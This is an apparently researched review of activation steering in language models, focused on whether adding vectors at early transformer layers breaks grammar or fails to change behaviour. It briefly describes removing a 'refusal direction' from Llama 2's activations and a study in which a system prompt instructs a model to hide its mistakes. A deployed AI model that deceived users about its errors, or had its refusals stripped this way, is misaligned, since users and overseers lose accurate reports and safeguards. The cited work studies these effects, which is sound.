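# Activation Steering at Early Transformer Layers and Its Effects on Output Quality

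## What activation steering is and how its effect on text is measured

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and output. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers have used such vectors to shift the sentiment or topic of a text and to make a chatbot flatter its users less. Users must choose which layer to add the vector to, and practitioners often avoid the first ones, saying that a vector added there breaks the grammar of the output or fails to change the behaviour. Checking these two claims requires some knowledge of what the addition does inside the model and how far to trust the scores researchers give the resulting text.

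### Where the vector goes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI that appears in much of the early work on steering, has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers for every token. This running vector is the token's residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 the two steps are:

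x ← x + Attention(LN(x))

x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

After the last layer, the model converts the stream of the final token into probabilities for the next token.

LN stands for layer normalization. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each coordinate:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In both forms, multiplying x by ten leaves the result practically unchanged, so attention and the MLP respond to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on its length relative to the stream's. A vector of length 10 barely changes the direction of a stream of length 1,000, but in a stream of length 5 it outweighs everything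 the model has computed so far.

The steering operation itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream of one token at the injection layer, the layer where the user intervenes. The steering vector v has as many coordinates as h, and the steering strength α is a single number. A negative α pushes the text away from the target behaviour. The remaining layers run on h' = h + αv instead of h. The relative size of the addition is the length of αv divided by the length of h. Because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, the same αv tends to have a larger relative size early in the model.

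Some papers add the vector to a layer's input and others to its output, so "layer 6" in two papers can mean places one layer apart. The introductory blog post *Implementing activation steering* notes that the vector can be added at nearly any module of the network, though the residual stream is the usual choice.

### The "Love" minus "Hate" vector

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that just two prompts can produce a usable steering vector without training. Its algorithm, Activation Addition, works as follows for the pair "Love" and "Hate".

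1. Pad the shorter of the two prompts with spaces on the right, until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on "Love" and record the residual stream of every token at the input of the chosen layer, for example layer 6 of 48.
3. Do the same with "Hate".
4. Subtract the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording, position by position. The difference is the steering vector.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, say "I hate you because", as far as the input of layer 6.
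6. Multiply the steering vector by the strength, for example 5, add it to the streams at the front of the prompt, and let the other layers run.

Every GPT-2-XL prompt begins with the same start marker, so the difference at that position is zero, and the addition directly alters only the first word or so of the user's prompt. Attention then carries the change to later tokens. One unsteered completion of "I hate you because" called the addressee disgusting. With the vector added, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

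The subtraction matters because a recording of "Love" presumably also contains whatever the model computes for any short prompt, and subtracting "Hate" cancels much of this. When Turner and colleagues added "Love" with only blank space as its counterpart, at layer 10 of 48 and strength 3, the completion was as hostile as before. Additions to later tokens of the prompt had stronger effects, but changing the very last token reliably broke the syntax, perhaps because the model then had no chance to integrate the change through its usual attention processing.

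### Vectors from many examples

A single pair of prompts is a noisy basis. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, where one letter stands for the target behaviour and the other for its opposite. The mean-difference vector is

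v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, target answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where N is the number of pairs and a(·) is the residual stream at the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues then added v to every token after the user's prompt, which is a much broader intervention than changing a word or two at the front.

If "A" is the target answer more often than "B", the vector partly encodes the letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomizes which letter marks the target behaviour to prevent this.

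One can also average over whole responses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, averages the activations over 72 responses that contain a concept and over 72 that do not, then subtracts the second average from the first. It also rescales the result to length one, which the two formulas above do not. Strengths from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, because a strength of 5 may multiply a vector of length one in one paper and a vector of any length in another.

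Trained steering vectors come from gradient descent. For the version in *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues froze the model and searched for the v that makes a set of desired responses most probable:

maximize over v: Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens; h replaced by h + v)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the desired response. The idea is older than its use in transformers. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts work from 2019 that optimized a vector until a frozen recurrent network produced one exact sentence. More recently, *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trains constant offsets at selected layers, again with all weights frozen. A mean-difference vector records how activations differ, and nothing in its calculation tests what the later layers will do with it. The gradient for a trained vector passes through all of those layers, and the training text is normally fluent, so a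 vector that wrecks the output scores badly during training. This difference between the two kinds is likely to matter most at early layers, where the vector has the longest way to go.

### Damaged text and unchanged behaviour

Suppose a user wants a model to bring up weddings and asks it to describe a morning. Here are two invented outputs:

- *Damaged text:* "Morning the wedding was of toast wedding, bride the bride was the was the was."
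- *Unchanged behaviour:* "I got up at seven, made coffee and walked to the station."

The user wanted neither the damaged text nor the unchanged text, but these two failures may have largely different causes and remedies. The damaged text would still score well if we only counted wedding words, and the unchanged text would get a perfect score if we only checked grammar.

Both failures occur in practice, sometimes with the same methods. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) applied three steering methods to base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. In the base models, steering that inserted a concept also made the text much less fluent. The instruction-tuned models scored close to the maximum for fluency, but the concept was mostly missing from their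 text.

*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that too little steering strength changes nothing and too much produces degenerate output, meaning text too broken to use. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found that the target behaviour and the side effects generally grow together as strength rises. This makes a comparison of layers at one fixed strength hard to interpret, because a layer that produces gibberish at strength 10 might produce well-steered prose at strength 2.

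### Measures of output quality

The oldest of the common measures is perplexity. A separate language model, which nobody has steered, assigns a probability to each token of the generated text, and

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

for a text of T tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text. Turner and colleagues used an OpenAI model, davinci-002, as the separate model. When they steered continuations of positive film reviews towards negative sentiment, the perplexity of text from OPT, a model released by Meta, rose from 8.95 to 24.2. Some of that increase is not damage at all: a hostile continuation of a friendly review is improbable however well it is written. (The same paper also reports the steered model's own perplexity on existing sentences. That figure shows how well the model still predicts human text, which is a different matter from how well it writes.)

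The more serious problem is that predictable text can be bad text. Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with fluency scores from a large judge model across 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of 0. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is not fluent but gets a low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Some ornate but good sentences from fine-tuned models got a high perplexity. Perplexity can still be useful in some cases. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose at high strengths of one uniform steering method, where a judge model also reported a loss of coherence. Whether perplexity detects a loss of quality seems to depend on how the text breaks down.

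The type-token ratio measures repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. Two rounds of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.3. In the same experiments, this ratio correlated with judged fluency at 0.81, better than any other measure that takes little compute. But it misses some bad text, since a string of random words with no repeats gets a perfect 1. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for methods that damage text in subtler ways than looping.

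For grammar, they compared how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occur in steered and unsteered text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This detects output that is only a string of nouns. However, it ignores word order, so a scrambled sentence can pass. It can also count a deliberate change of style as an error. Most evaluations use a judge model to assess grammar.

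Such a judge is a second language model with written instructions for scoring. Wu and colleagues had theirs give 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). Fluency needs its own score because the concept score is blind to it by design: the judge prompt in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which follows the *AxBench* scheme, tells the judge to look for the concept without regard for grammar or coherence, and a separate call produces each rating so that none can influence another. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

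overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. A response with scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. But gibberish about weddings (F = 0) and a fluent text without any wedding in it (C = 0) both get 0. Anyone who wants to know which failure occurred at a given layer has to look at the separate scores.

Judges' ratings match human ratings reasonably well. Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 texts by hand and matched the judge's fluency rating exactly in 1,004 cases, with a chance-corrected agreement (linear kappa) of 0.62. Judges can also detect damage that other tests miss. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a loss of coherence in steered models that could not be predicted from declines on knowledge and fluency benchmarks. The loss can be large. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

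A three-point scale is coarse, though, and a text that remains intact can still change in unintended ways. Adarsh and colleagues had a judge rate 15 properties of the text, such as formality, depth of reasoning and use of evidence, across three models and 11 datasets. Steering significantly shifted the rated property in 424 of 495 tests. No property had a correlation with perplexity above 0.38.

These figures are usually averages, which can hide a minority of ruined outputs. The rate of degenerate output measures how common those outputs are. *VISPA* (2026), a system that steers models towards chosen human values, reports a repetition rate, a gibberish rate and the average response length alongside perplexity, which was 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without. The gibberish rate depends on how "gibberish" is defined, and it doesn't count text that is clumsy but readable.

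Some experiments measure the effect of steering without generating text. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, chose their injection layer by its effect on multiple-choice answers. This is a fair test of whether steering at a layer can change the target behaviour, but it doesn't show whether text generated with that steering would be grammatical.

### Which layers count as early

Models differ in depth, so a layer number means little without the total. What counts is relative depth, the number of layers that have already run divided by the number of layers in the model. Early layers are roughly the first quarter. With numbering from 0, six layers have run when a stream reaches the input of layer 6:

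| Layers in the model | Relative depth at layer 6 | First quarter ends after | Same relative depth as layer 6 of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 21% | 7 layers | layer 6 |
| 48 | 12.5% | 12 layers | about layer 10 |
| 62 | 10% | 15 to 16 layers | about layer 13 |

Layer 6 is the last early layer in the 28-layer model but less than halfway through the early layers of the 62-layer model. This difference also affects published comparisons. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, which is about three quarters of the way through the 26-layer version and about halfway through the 42-layer one. Relative depth is still only a convention, because two models may not have completed the same processing by the time a quarter of their layers have run. A process that takes a fixed number of layers, for example, would end at a smaller fraction of a deeper model.

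## What happens to the text when the injection layer is varied

Researchers look for a good injection layer by running a layer sweep, in which they apply the same steering at one layer after another and compare the results. They usually look for the strongest change in behaviour and often don't measure text quality at each layer. A low score at an early layer can then mean either that the vector had no effect or that it wrecked the output.

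### Early layers that worked

The clearest success at early layers comes from GPT-2-XL (48 layers). Turner and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings". They added it to one layer at a time, at strength 1, near the start of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". For each layer, they generated 200 completions of 40 tokens and counted the wedding-related words in them.

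The steering vector worked even when it was injected at the first layer. Its effect grew until layer 6, which is in the first quarter of the model, and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

Steering at the first layer may have worked because adding a "weddings" vector recorded there is close to inserting the word into the prompt. Before the first layer runs, the stream contains little more than the model's stored vector for each token. Turner and colleagues find this explanation plausible for simple cases but reject it as a general account of their method. When they added the difference between the stored vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, the text became hardly any angrier, whereas adding the difference recorded at layer 20 had a strong effect.

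However, counting words could not reveal broken grammar. The sweep also sampled with a frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared. The penalty discourages repetition loops, so it may have hidden this common kind of damage.

The paper illustrates the quality of text steered at early layers only with single examples. At layer 6 and strength 15, a vector for "Intent to praise" minus "Intent to hurt" turned an abusive prompt into compliments. The completion was readable but began to repeat itself ("the other thing is, the other thing is"). At layer 10 and strength 7, a vector meant to make the model shout after the word "goose" produced run-together words and nonsense. A wedding vector broke the text at layer 20 and strength 100. Because these examples use three different vectors, we can't use them to determine which layer is the most fragile.

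Turner and colleagues also write that middle layers are the most effective, "as expected from past work". This claim is hard to reconcile with a peak at layer 6, and one of the two earlier works they cite for it studied a maze-solving network, not a language model. Their notes suggest that the best layer depends on the concept. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6, while the "Conspiracy" vector, which they describe as more abstract, worked better at layer 23, close to the middle. Both figures come from informal searches that usually covered layers 6 to 24, so "Love" may have worked just as well below layer 6.

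The wedding result doesn't seem to be peculiar to GPT-2-XL. In GPT-J (28 layers), the same researchers report similar effects from the wedding vector at different layers, including 6 and 16, although they measured these on existing text.

Early layers also did better in a model that takes images as input. *Line of Sight* (2025) scored both the steering effect and the coherence of the text, and found that vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. The likely reason is that the model had already moved the information it needed out of the image tokens by then. Setting the residual streams of all image tokens to zero was catastrophic in the early layers, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to the coherence of the descriptions. The advantage of early layers may therefore apply only to vectors that act on image tokens.

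### Later peaks for honesty, flattery and personas

Most layer sweeps on chat models test behaviours broader than a topic, and the best layers are later. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat (32 layers) and Llama 2 13B Chat (40 layers) on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), refusal and hallucination. They added each mean-difference vector at strengths of 1 and −1 and scored 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 in the 7B model (a relative depth of about 41%) and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model (35 to 38%).

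Early layers had a weaker effect in this test, but it is unclear why. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer letter for the target behaviour. That probability would barely change if the vector had little effect on the model, but it also might not rise if the vector scrambled the model's processing, since nothing would make the model favour the target letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of free text fell at larger strengths, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers, but they did not compare text quality across layers. They also kept the strength fixed, so the size of the vector relative to the model's activations could differ from layer to layer, as it could in most of these sweeps.

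Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are mean-difference vectors for character traits, computed from activations recorded while a model answered questions under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait. According to *Steering at the Source*, which reuses their settings, they tested every fourth layer to find the most effective ones. In Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), the best was layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), it was layer 16. All of these are at or past the middle of the model. Testing every fourth layer covers only about seven layers of a 28-layer model, at most two of them early, so the search gives little evidence about differences among early layers.

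*Steering at the Source* adds a finer sweep on the same two models, with six personas. The researchers steered the output of each attention and MLP step before it joined the residual stream, using a strength of 2.5 and a vector recorded at the same place. Only one attention step in each model greatly amplified the trait, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. The trait stayed weak when they steered early layers, which is consistent with the complaint that early steering fails to change behaviour. But a vector recorded at the output of a single early step contains only what that step contributes to the persona, which may be very little. A vector recorded in the full residual stream could behave differently.

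The largest model with a detailed sweep is Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests whether steering can restore the model's honesty or compassion after a hostile system prompt instructs it to hide its mistakes or dismiss a user's distress. The paper compares uniform addition, the usual h + αv, with two methods that change only the tokens whose activations look dishonest or dismissive. A judge model scores the target trait and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100.

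Honesty was highest around layer 26, at about 62 to 77 depending on the method, with coherence at about 87 to 89. Compassion was highest at layer 29, at about 71 to 78, with coherence at about 87 to 95. These peaks are only six to nine layers past the first quarter of the model. For uniform addition, strength 1 meant the average gap between the two kinds of answers at that layer, so the vector's size was at least partly adapted to each layer. Even so, small changes in layer or strength made this method's results sharply worse. The researchers discuss the peaks and the layers after them, but they do not distinguish damaged text from unchanged behaviour in the weaker results from the first 20 layers.

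Two other recent sweeps also favour later layers, but they add little about early ones. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool with adjustable style controls, tested six layers of Qwen3.5-4B between 12 and 25, at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5. A judge model assessed 72 combinations of layer, prompt and style. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent mix of visible change and fluent text, while layers outside this band more often gave weak steering or unstable output. Even layer 12 is past the first quarter of the model, so the sweep did not test early layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered emotions in three multimodal models, and again the best layers formed a narrow band from the middle onwards. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering several layers in this band was about 26 times stronger than steering a single layer chosen by another criterion, but that comparison changed the number of layers as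 well as their position.

### Reports of broken text at early layers

The most direct account of grammatical damage is Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground*, a post from the finance software company Ramp about a chatbot that users can steer towards any concept. The company began with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (28 layers). In its experiments, steering early layers corrupted syntax and grammar, while steering late layers made the text less fluent but did little to change what the model wrote about. Only a narrow band in the middle worked well. The post gives no error rates, steering strengths or sample texts for the early layers.

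Ramp Labs then moved to Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) and again described damage to basic language abilities from steering below layer 16, about a quarter of the way through the model, or above layer 53. Its main experiment excluded both ranges, so it has no data on the early layers. In that experiment, a judge model rated the coherence of 1,280 texts, which combined eight selections of layers between 16 and 53 with five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. The post also contains a table of "layer sweep results", but the table gives rates of degenerate output for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B at two strengths each and does not break them down by layer.

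Under strong steering, Qwen also switched to Mandarin in the middle of English answers. When steered towards pizza, for example, it wrote half a sentence in Chinese. Ramp Labs suspects, but did not test, that strong steering disrupts the model's later training as an English-speaking assistant and uncovers habits from its original training text. The switch also happened when the company steered the otherwise useful middle layers too strongly, so it does not specifically indicate early-layer damage. Gemma kept to English but fell into repetition.

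Ramp Labs' finding that early layers "corrupt grammar" is a practitioner's observation from a small experiment. It is useful because the company saw the same effect in two models and had no obvious reason to prefer one layer over another. But readers cannot tell from it whether a smaller steering strength would have solved the problem. Ramp Labs also warns against treating its findings as general properties of these models.

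Another report does have numbers. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat (32 layers). One had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations during training to make it more robust. The researchers computed a direction associated with refusing requests and removed it from the residual stream:

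h' = h − (r · h) r

where r is the direction, scaled to length one. They repeated this with directions from different layers. With directions from layers 2 to 4, the adversarially trained version gave unusually many invalid responses. In the discussion of the forum version, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, one of the researchers put the share at layer 4 at 25%. At layers 2 and 3 it was 100%, and the researchers had read the completions by hand.

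The text is clearly broken in this case, but the result may not tell us much about ordinary steering. The intervention removes a component of the stream instead of adding a chosen vector, so it has no strength setting to turn down. The paper also describes the invalid responses as an anomaly of the adversarially trained version. That version was trained with disturbances at layer 4, which might explain the result there but not at layers 2 and 3. It is also unclear where the direction was removed. The methods section describes removing it at every layer, while the results section describes removing it at the layer it came from. If it was removed at every layer, a direction recorded at layer 2 was taken out of all 32 layers, and the damage could have arisen anywhere in the model.

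*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared steering at early and late layers, but measured exam accuracy rather than grammar. It steered Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At fixed strengths, steering generally worked better at later layers than at earlier ones, and large strengths lowered accuracy at early layers. The researchers attribute this to residual stream vectors getting longer in later layers.

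Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for reading the text. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-7B rose about equally whether the researchers amplified or suppressed a trait, although coherence fell much faster when they amplified it. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. The researchers write that such tests miss "early breakdowns", meaning breakdowns at low strength. They steered at layers 16 and 20 rather than at early layers, but their results suggest that a sweep could report stable benchmark scores at an early layer even if the text there was unusable.

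### Broken text at later layers

Damage is not confined to early layers, and the published numbers for later ones are more dramatic. In the Gemma 3 sweep, Ramp Labs steered whole blocks of neighbouring layers at once:

| Layers steered together | Strength | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spread-out layers (23, 29, 35, 41, 47) | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 layers in the middle | 0.75 | 13% |
| 12 later layers (35–46) | 0.55 | 83% |
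| 13 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 57% |
| 19 middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 layers from 16 to 53 | 0.35 | 73% |

Each percentage is based on only about 30 texts. The fairest comparison is between the two 12-layer blocks, because they are the same size. Steering the later block produced broken text far more often, and at a lower strength.

Ramp Labs concludes that late layers are extremely sensitive, but its other results make this less certain. The best single layer in the sweep was layer 41, which lies inside the block that collapsed (layers 35 to 46). Layers 35 and 41 also belong to the group of five that produced no degenerate output. These layers seem to tolerate some steering, but not the accumulated effect of additions at twelve consecutive layers. Ramp Labs favors a different explanation for the success of the five spread-out layers, which is that all five can attend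 to the full text. In Gemma 3, only every sixth layer can do this, while the others are limited to a window of 1,024 tokens. The five layers are also fewer and further apart than the twelve, so the sweep cannot separate these explanations. Layers 35 to 46 are also not especially late, since they cover relative depths of about 56% to 74%.

In Llama-3.3-70B, uniform addition at high strengths severely reduced the coherence of compassionate answers beyond layer 30 of 80, just after the best layer. The two selective methods worked well over a wider range of layers and strengths. If layer position alone caused the damage, all three methods should suffer about equally, so much of the damage probably depends on how far the method pushes each token.

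*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that text lost coherence when steering was applied at layer 24 of a model with 2 billion parameters, a relative depth of 92%. The researchers attribute this to the size of the added vector. They scaled it by the length of the residual stream, which jumped from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, so the same nominal strength added a vector about 2.5 times as long. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because if the vector and the stream grew together, their relative size stayed about the same, and layer normalization would remove most of the difference in length. The last layers may be fragile for some other reason, perhaps because so few layers remain to compensate for the change.

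### Comparisons at equal relative size

A fair test of early layers would steer at each layer in turn, keep the vector's relative size constant, and measure the grammar or perplexity of the output. No published sweep seems to do all of this, although two papers from 2026 come close.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) multiplied each vector by the average length of the activations at its layer, so that a given strength meant roughly the same relative size at every layer. The researchers used coherence as a pass-or-fail check and excluded settings that broke the text. This is sensible for studying behaviour, but it discards the information needed to compare damage. The dose series they report comes from layer 30, a late layer, of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. A vector as long as the average activation at that layer had a strong effect on behaviour, and one 1.5 times as long broke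 coherence.

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) added a longer and longer vector to the residual stream, along the output direction of a single neuron, until the text became repetitive or scrambled. This happened when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the stream in Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.31 times as long in Gemma models. This ratio depended mainly on the model family and only weakly on depth. If ordinary steering vectors behave the same way, the text should break down at about the same ratio whether the vector is added at early or later layers. A vector of fixed length would then be more likely to break the text at early layers only because the stream is shorter there.

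It is not yet known whether mean-difference vectors behave the same way as single neurons. Liu worked with a selected set of neurons and tested his predictions on 15 others, whereas a mean-difference vector combines the output of many neurons. His predictions of the collapse point were also about twice as accurate in what he calls "bulk layers", presumably those away from either end of the model, as they were overall. The rule may therefore be least reliable in early layers, where users most want to know whether it holds.

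### The sweeps side by side

In the last column, "early" means the first quarter of the model, except for *Line of Sight* and *Control Reinforcement Learning*, which compare earlier layers with later ones in general.

| Source | Model and number of layers | Target | Layers and strength | What was measured | Best layers | Result at early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, 48 | Weddings | Each layer; 1 | Wedding words | 6 | Worked from the first layer; text quality unmeasured |
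| *Line of Sight* | Vision-language model | Image content | Several layers; equal size | Steering effect and coherence | Earlier layers | Worked |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, 32; 13B Chat, 40 | Seven behaviours | Each layer; 1 and −1 | Multiple-choice answers | 13; 14–15 | Weaker effect; no text generated |
| Chen and colleagues, as described in *Steering at the Source* | Qwen2.5-7B, 28; Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | Personas | Every fourth layer | Effectiveness of steering | 20 (16 for hallucination); 16 | Less effective than the chosen layers |
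| *Steering at the Source* | Same two models | Six personas | Attention and MLP outputs; 2.5 | Judge's trait score | Attention in 20 (19 for hallucination); 14 | Little change in behaviour |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 | Honesty; compassion | Each layer; several strengths | Judge's trait and coherence scores | 26; 29 | Below the peak; type of failure not described |
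| *DimSteer* | Qwen3.5-4B | Writing style | Six layers, 12–25; 1.5 and −1.5 | Judge's ratings | 18–24 | Not tested |
| *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* | Three multimedia models | Emotions | Single layers and groups | Steering effect | Middle to late | No separate result |
| Ramp Labs | Qwen 2.5 7B, 28 | Various concepts | Not stated | Company's observations | Middle | Broke grammar; no numbers |
| Ramp Labs | Gemma 3 27B, 62 | Four concepts | Groups within 16–53; 0.05–0.75 | Judge's coherence score, degenerate output | 41 alone; five spread-out layers together | Broke grammar, by the company's account; not in the sweep |
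| Abbas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, adversarially trained, 32 | Removal of a refusal direction | Directions from different layers; no strength | Valid and invalid responses | 14 | Broke the text at layers 2 and 3, and in part at layer 4 |
| *Control Reinforcement Learning* | Gemma 2 2B, 26 | Autoencoder features | Many layers; fixed strengths | MMLU accuracy | Later layers | Lower accuracy at large strengths; text quality unmeasured |

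## How large the added vector is relative to what an early layer holds

Most of the layer sweeps described so far used the same steering strengths at every layer, although the residual stream has a smaller norm in early layers. An early layer can therefore seem easily disrupted by steering when the added vector was too large relative to the layer's activations.

### Why the residual stream lengthens with depth

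Every attention and MLP step adds an update f to the stream x, and the new length follows from

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x. The dot product ⟨x, f⟩ is positive if the two vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Since ‖f‖² is positive, even an update at right angles lengthens the stream, and only an update that points clearly against the stream can shorten it. Figliolia and Millidge argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) that a long run of opposing updates is unlikely in a space with so many dimensions. Updates are more likely to point the same way as the stream, because each layer computes its update from the stream.

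Adding an update at every layer doesn't by itself make the stream grow quickly. A hundred updates of length 1, all at right angles to each other, add up to a stream of length 10. For the stream to grow by a fixed percentage per layer, the updates have to get longer too. They do in GPT-2-XL, where the stream of an ordinary token grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of 48. An update at right angles to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream to cause this growth.

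Models may learn to write new content at a slightly larger size, instead of erasing old content, because of normalization. To erase old content, a layer would have to subtract exactly the right amount, which is hard to calculate because normalization removes the input's original length. Adding larger new content is easier and makes the old content count for less. This explanation is a guess.

The growth is also uneven. Turner and colleagues found a large jump between layers 0 and 2 of GPT-2-XL, so the 4.5% rate does not apply to the first layers. It also does not apply to the first token of a prompt, whose stream often contains massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. In some other models, the stream shrinks over part of the depth. The jump that *Look Before You Steer* reports near the end of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) amounts to roughly 58% per layer.

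Figliolia and Millidge also built a model in which each layer turns the stream by a controlled amount, whatever the stream's length. The stream in standard models was up to 120 times longer than in this one. That ratio compares two architectures, so it doesn't measure how much the stream grows from the first layer to the last.

The figures in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are unusable. The paper reports exponential growth in several models and gives LLaMA-3.2-1B as an example, with a mean length of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers. The numbers may belong to one of the paper's 32-layer models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, but the paper does not resolve the mismatch. Its derivation also assumes that the update points roughly along the stream, then mistakenly uses the formula for an update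 at right angles to it.

### From relative size to the angle of the turn

In this notation, the relative size of the addition is

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

If the steering vector v is at right angles to the stream h, the two are the short sides of a right triangle, and the steered stream h' is the long side. Its length is ‖h‖ · √(1 + r²), where r = ‖v‖/‖h‖, and the angle between h and h' is arctan(r).

The next attention or MLP step normalizes h' before using it. This shrinks everything in the stream by the factor √(1 + r²), so the old content keeps only

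1 / √(1 + r²)

of its former share. At r = 1, the stream turns by 45 degrees and the old content keeps 71%.

Now take one fixed vector and add it at different layers of GPT-2-XL. With growth of 1.045 per layer, the stream at layer 40 is 1.045³⁴ ≈ 4.5 times as long as at layer 6, so the same vector is about 4.5 times larger relative to the stream at layer 6. If r is 0.45 at layer 40, the other layers look like this:

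| Injection layer (of 48) | Relative size r | Turn | Old content kept | Strength needed for r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 64° | 45% | 0.22 × original |
| 12 | 1.5 | 57° | 54% | 0.29 × original |
| 20 | 1.1 | 47° | 68% | 0.41 × original |
| 30 | 0.70 | 35° | 82% | 0.64 × original |
| 40 | 0.45 | 24° | 91% | original |

The added vector changes the residual stream moderately at layer 40, but at layer 6 it is twice as long as the stream it is added to. A user who moved the vector from layer 40 to layer 6 would have to cut its strength to less than a quarter of the original to turn the stream by the same angle.

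Real steering vectors are rarely at right angles to the stream. The part of v that points along h only lengthens the stream, and normalization removes this effect, so the turn is smaller. If part of v points against h, the turn is larger. The percentages also do not measure text quality. Old content reduced to 45% keeps its original proportions, and a later layer may or may not be able to use it.

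### Anger, noise and random text in GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues measured the relative size of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector across the layers of GPT-2-XL, at strength 1 and with the prompt "I think you're". The relative size fell throughout the forward pass.

This result goes further than the worked example, since the vector seems to have been recorded again at each layer, as in most sweeps. For this pair of words, the recorded difference grew more slowly than the residual stream, so a fixed strength gives a larger relative size at early layers and needs correcting. The same may not be true of vectors for broader behaviours such as honesty, which come from quite different texts.

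At layer 20, the vector was effective at strength 10, producing text that was angry but readable. At that strength, the vector was nearly ten times as long as the stream. By the formula above, adding it turns the stream by about 84 degrees and leaves the old content with about 10% of its former share. Turner and colleagues estimate that the steering vector determines around 90% of the result.

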